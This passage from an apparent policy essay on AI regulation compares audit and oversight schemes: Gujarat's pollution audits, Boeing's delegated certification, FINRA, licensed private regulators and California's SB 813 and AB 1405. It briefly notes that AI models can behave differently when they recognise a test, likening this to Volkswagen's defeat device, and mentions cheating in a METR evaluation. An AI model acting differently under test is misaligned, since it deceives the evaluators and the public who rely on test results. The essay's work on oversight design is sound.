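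The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

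The trial can't show which change mattered most, because the factories received all of them together. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change works only alongside the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency. If nobody repeated the readings, a factory could secretly pay its assigned auditor to lie. And an assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements would have reason to skip them.

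Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in a revised audit scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. 3ie supported the trial, so it has some interest in presenting it as a success, and the scheme's adoption does not show that the regulator ran it well in the years that followed.

A similar system for AI would have developers pay into a common fund, from which a public body would assign and pay evaluators. Suppose an evaluator could gain $500,000 by hiding a bad result. If a government laboratory repeated one test in five and always caught a lie in the tests it repeated, getting caught would have to cost the evaluator at least $2.5 million to cancel the expected gain from lying. The loss of future contracts might cost a large evaluator that much, but deterring a small one might also require a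 legal penalty.

Repeat checks work best when two honest testers would get nearly the same answer. Testers measuring smoke from a boiler would, but the result of METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how the testers counted cheating. Random assignment also needs many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, whereas only a handful of organisations can currently test a frontier model for biological risks. Where these conditions hold, the arrangement makes safety easier to verify and gives evaluators less reason to please developers. Officials still cannot use it to find out whether a cheaper safeguard would have worked.

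### Boeing's own inspectors

A regulator can also let a company's employees certify parts of its product. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this because aircraft makers know their designs best and government inspectors are expensive. In March 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that the FAA would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

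Under an older system, the FAA appointed the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they could report to it directly. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these engineers itself, through a unit that the FAA authorises. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work while the company developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

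The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots should learn about it did not know. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

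An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not presented the software to the FAA as one complete system, so officials could not easily see how its parts affected each other. The panel also found that the FAA had too few specialists, and it found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's certification staff. The US House transportation committee was harsher in September 2020, describing cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a problem but did not tell the agency. In a survey Boeing conducted in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

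Some inquiries blamed delegation, but a committee appointed by the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures and that delegation was worth keeping. American passenger airlines had also gone more than nine years without a fatal accident before April 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. A more suspicious agency might have been deceived too, but one with more specialists would have had a better chance of asking the right questions.

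In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and required companies to disclose more about critical systems. It also allowed civil penalties for interfering with these employees' work.

Delegating checks to a company's own employees saves public money, but by itself it doesn't make safety or costs easier to verify. The regulator has to trust employees whose salary and promotion depend on the company. An AI regulator could reasonably let developers' staff run routine tests and repeat some of them itself. Boeing's experience suggests that the regulator should examine new kinds of risk itself, and that developers' staff must be able to contact the regulator without asking a manager.

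### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the model for Demis Hassabis's proposal, is a private nonprofit that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and punishes violations. Member firms fund it through fees. It also keeps the fines it imposes, but its policy excludes them from its ordinary budget so that it has no reason to punish firms for money. Its board has 11 public members, 10 from the industry, and the chief executive. Small firms elect three of the industry members and large firms another three, so the largest firms can't fill all the industry's seats.

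The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has considerable power over FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, must approve most of them before they take effect, and can rewrite existing ones. It can also inspect FINRA and overturn its penalties. Most brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA, which can demand documents and testimony from them. A broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

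The economists Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty explained in 2005 how this kind of supervision can work. A self-regulator that serves its members will investigate too little, because the members pay for investigations while their customers receive much of the benefit. But if the government will step in whenever enforcement becomes too weak, the self-regulator has a reason to investigate just enough to keep the government out. The public supervisor may then have a large effect while doing very few investigations itself. This works only if the threat is credible. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face no such threat if it had no public supervisor and Congress seemed unlikely to act.

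FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied American financial advisers between 2005 and 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob (2021) studied brokers who had persuaded arbitrators to remove complaints from their public records, and found that they were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. FINRA made such removals harder in 2023.

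Both studies show that FINRA's enforcement leaves serious gaps, but neither compares FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, so they don't show that self-regulation caused the gaps. Public supervision of FINRA also had gaps. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had done little or nothing to review FINRA's governance and executive pay.

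Courts may also limit what a private regulator can do. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. An AI standards body that could keep models off the market would probably face the same objection if no public agency reviewed its decisions.

FINRA's power to demand records makes misconduct easier to verify, and SEC review makes it harder for large brokers to write rules that disadvantage small ones. But FINRA mostly investigates past conduct, using trading records and customers' complaints. An AI body with the same powers could check whether a developer had followed its own procedures, but would find it much harder to check whether a new model was safe.

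### Competing private regulators

A government could license several private regulators and make them compete, instead of relying on one industry body. Hadfield and Clark first published this idea in 2019 and develop it in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to use such a regulator.

One proposal for licensed private regulators is based on the view that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, but that letting industry write them gives private companies decisions that belong to voters. A government would set the result it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. Private regulators would develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence. Every company the law covers would then have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which could set requirements, monitor the company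 and penalise violations. The government would audit the regulators and could set rules to stop them from competing by being lenient.

Competition among private regulators should reward those that invent cheaper or more accurate tests, such as software that continuously samples a bank's transactions. It is one of the few arrangements that could lower compliance costs, because a regulator that demanded useless paperwork would lose customers to one that didn't. The regulators' prices would also give officials a rough idea of what testing costs.

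Companies may also prefer a regulator that misses things. Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York. Garages with more local competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. Gujarat's old audit system had a similar weakness, because factories chose among state-certified private auditors and competition drove the price below the cost of an honest audit. Hadfield and Clark would have the government check the regulators' results, which Gujarat rarely did, and their proposal depends heavily on how well the government does this.

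Checking results is feasible for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the government will accept one major incident per model every 100 years, and a private regulator oversees five models. Even a regulator that only just met this target would have a major incident about once every 20 years, so officials could not tell a good regulator from a bad one by waiting for incidents.

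### What to pay a private regulator for

Paying private regulators for each unsafe company they catch may give them no reason to be good at their job. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways of paying them, using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

In the model, a regulator can be thorough or careless. In the main example, a thorough regulator spends 1 unit of money and has a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a careless regulator never detects one. AI companies can see which kind of regulator they have before deciding whether to develop their systems safely.

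The government can offer regulators a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Alternatively, it can pay every regulator 1.2 and take the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant" incentive. The table shows the regulator's average profit.

| How the AI companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, careless |
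|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row is the most important because it shows the case where a thorough regulator prevents harm. Under the bounty system, that regulator earns nothing, because companies behave well and it has nobody to catch. Regulators therefore learn to be careless, and companies then learn that they can be unsafe. Under the vigilant system, a thorough regulator earns 0.2 and a careless one earns nothing.

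The payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are the profits of a careless and a thorough regulator before any payment, and p_l is the chance that a careless one detects an unsafe company. In the example, g must be more than 1. If a careless regulator detected unsafe companies half the time, g would have to be more than 1.33. A very large payment has its own cost, because regulators may then slow down companies even when the risk is low.

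The vigilant system also has a weakness, shown in the first row. When every company is already safe, a careless regulator earns more than a thorough one, so regulators may grow complacent until companies start taking risks again.

A more serious difficulty is that the model assumes the government always discovers what the private regulator missed. If it discovered only half of the failures, a careless regulator in the last row would keep its payment half the time and earn an average of 0.6, three times as much as a thorough one. The government would have to raise the payment above 2 to make thoroughness more profitable. So private regulators can extend a government's ability to test AI models but can't replace it, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge.

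The model also matches each company with a regulator, so companies can't shop for a lenient one, and it rules out bribery. We can therefore use it to work out how to reward effort, but not to answer the objection based on New York's garages.

### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create parts of a market for AI auditors but do not require developers to use it.

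SB 813 directs a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" that assess AI risks. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it the first such law in the United States, but describes it as voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer may pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must report changes in its funding and methods each year. The agency can suspend or remove an organisation that has a conflict of interest or has made false claims.

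The bill started out much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Fathom sponsored it, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that private bodies would originally have certified AI models, and could have withdrawn certification from models that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued the developer of a certified model for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

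That presumption could have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. If a developer faces a $100 million claim and certification cuts its chance of losing from 40% to 20%, the certificate is worth $20 million. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the outcome, so a developer gains less by influencing its auditor. The developer also has less reason to hire an auditor, so the law may have little effect unless customers, insurers or other laws start to require assessments.

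AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids auditors to assess their own work or have business ties that would be expected to impair their independence. This might stop Accenture from conducting such an audit of Anthropic while the two run a joint business group. Auditors must also describe any important evidence they couldn't see, which would make it harder for a developer to present a narrow inspection as a full one.

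However, the audit report goes to the company that paid for it, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. The developer still chooses its auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's work. These are the main features that Gujarat's trial changed. AB 1405 lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct and protects the auditor's employees who do so, but somebody has to notice the misconduct first.

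An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only forbids them to seek or accept such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor can finish a favourable report and immediately apply to the developer. The law is stricter about movement in the other direction. An audit firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in the work under review.

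The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) puts the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. Auditors will pay registration fees, which could discourage small ones, although the law limits the fees to the reasonable cost of running the programme. California will learn from the registry who audits AI systems and what methods they say they use. It will learn little from either law about what safety costs, and the laws will make safety easier to verify only if developers volunteer for good audits.

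### Officials who can run the tests

Repeat checks, delegated certification and private regulators all need a government that can recognise bad work. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, good technical staff raise the chance that an agency finds hard evidence.

Independent testing can expose cheating that official tests miss, as the Volkswagen scandal shows. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American pollution limits in the laboratory because their software detected the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. In 2014 researchers from West Virginia University, working with a nonprofit, measured emissions on ordinary roads and found that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. California's air regulator then ran its own tests and kept questioning the company's explanations. Volkswagen admitted the cheating in September 2015, after regulators threatened not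 to approve its next models.

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, so officials should vary their tests and keep some secret. Officials who run a test themselves also learn how much time and money it takes. If a developer says that a test takes six months and $90 million, a government laboratory that has done it in six weeks for $20 million has good reason to object. In-house staff are therefore unusual in making both safety and some costs easier to verify. However, they can't easily learn what a safeguard costs inside a developer's systems, and they can do very little if the developer refuses them access.

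The people who can do this work are also the people developers want to hire. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents seemed lower in quality. But an official can also impress future employers by being tough. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been more aggressive in enforcement, although those who joined firms that defended clients against the SEC showed some signs of leniency.

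Banning officials from moving to industry for a year or two after they leave government would reduce what a developer could gain by promising them jobs. It would not make safety claims easier to check, and might make them harder to check if the ban deterred experts from joining the government. It would probably be better to stop officials from working on matters involving any company with which they are discussing a job, and to limit longer bans to those who make decisions about particular developers. Higher salaries would help too, but no government is likely to match what frontier developers pay.

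### Published drafts and seats for rivals

Open procedure gives a developer's opponents a chance to correct its claims. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that an official who knows very little can still reach the right decision if the parties have opposing interests and can prove what they say, because somebody will want to reveal any fact that would change the decision. For example, a rival could use its own invoices to show that a developer had exaggerated the cost of a test. Relying on rivals is one of the best ways to learn about costs because the official doesn't have to examine anyone's accounts.

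Relying on competing parties to inform a regulator fails if they can't prove their claims or all benefit from the same secret. Developers might agree, for example, to hide from regulators how cheaply they could monitor their models. SB 813 requires the state's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These groups will work better if the engineers come from companies with different interests, such as a maker of open-weight models and a developer that sells only closed ones, because three leading developers with similar products might just agree with each other.

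Some groups can have more influence than others even when an agency publishes its draft rules for comment. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined 40 American regulations and found that agencies changed their final rules in response to comments from business, but showed little sign of responding to others. Business may have made better arguments, since its comments often contained more technical detail. Wendy Wagner and colleagues (2011) studied federal rules on toxic air pollution and found that, before the drafts appeared, industry had far more contact with officials than public-interest groups did. An AI agency should therefore disclose its meetings with developers while it is writing a draft, when the draft is still easy to change.

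In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a seat in negotiations between a regulator and a firm, and access to all the information the regulator sees. The group could then expose an official who had become too friendly with the firm. Firms might try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its seat. This arrangement makes existing evidence about safety harder to hide, but it doesn't produce new evidence.

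Small charities often can't afford to send an engineer to months of meetings. California's utility regulator has long dealt with this problem by paying groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions and recovering the cost from utility companies' customers. An AI agency could pay such groups from a fee on large developers, as long as the developers had no say in who received the money.

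Some tests have to stay secret. A full description of a test for biological weapons could help somebody build such a weapon, and a published cybersecurity test may end up in a model's training data. The agency could show such tests to a few outsiders with security clearance, including at least one from a rival developer and one from a public-interest group, and publish their objections with the dangerous details removed.
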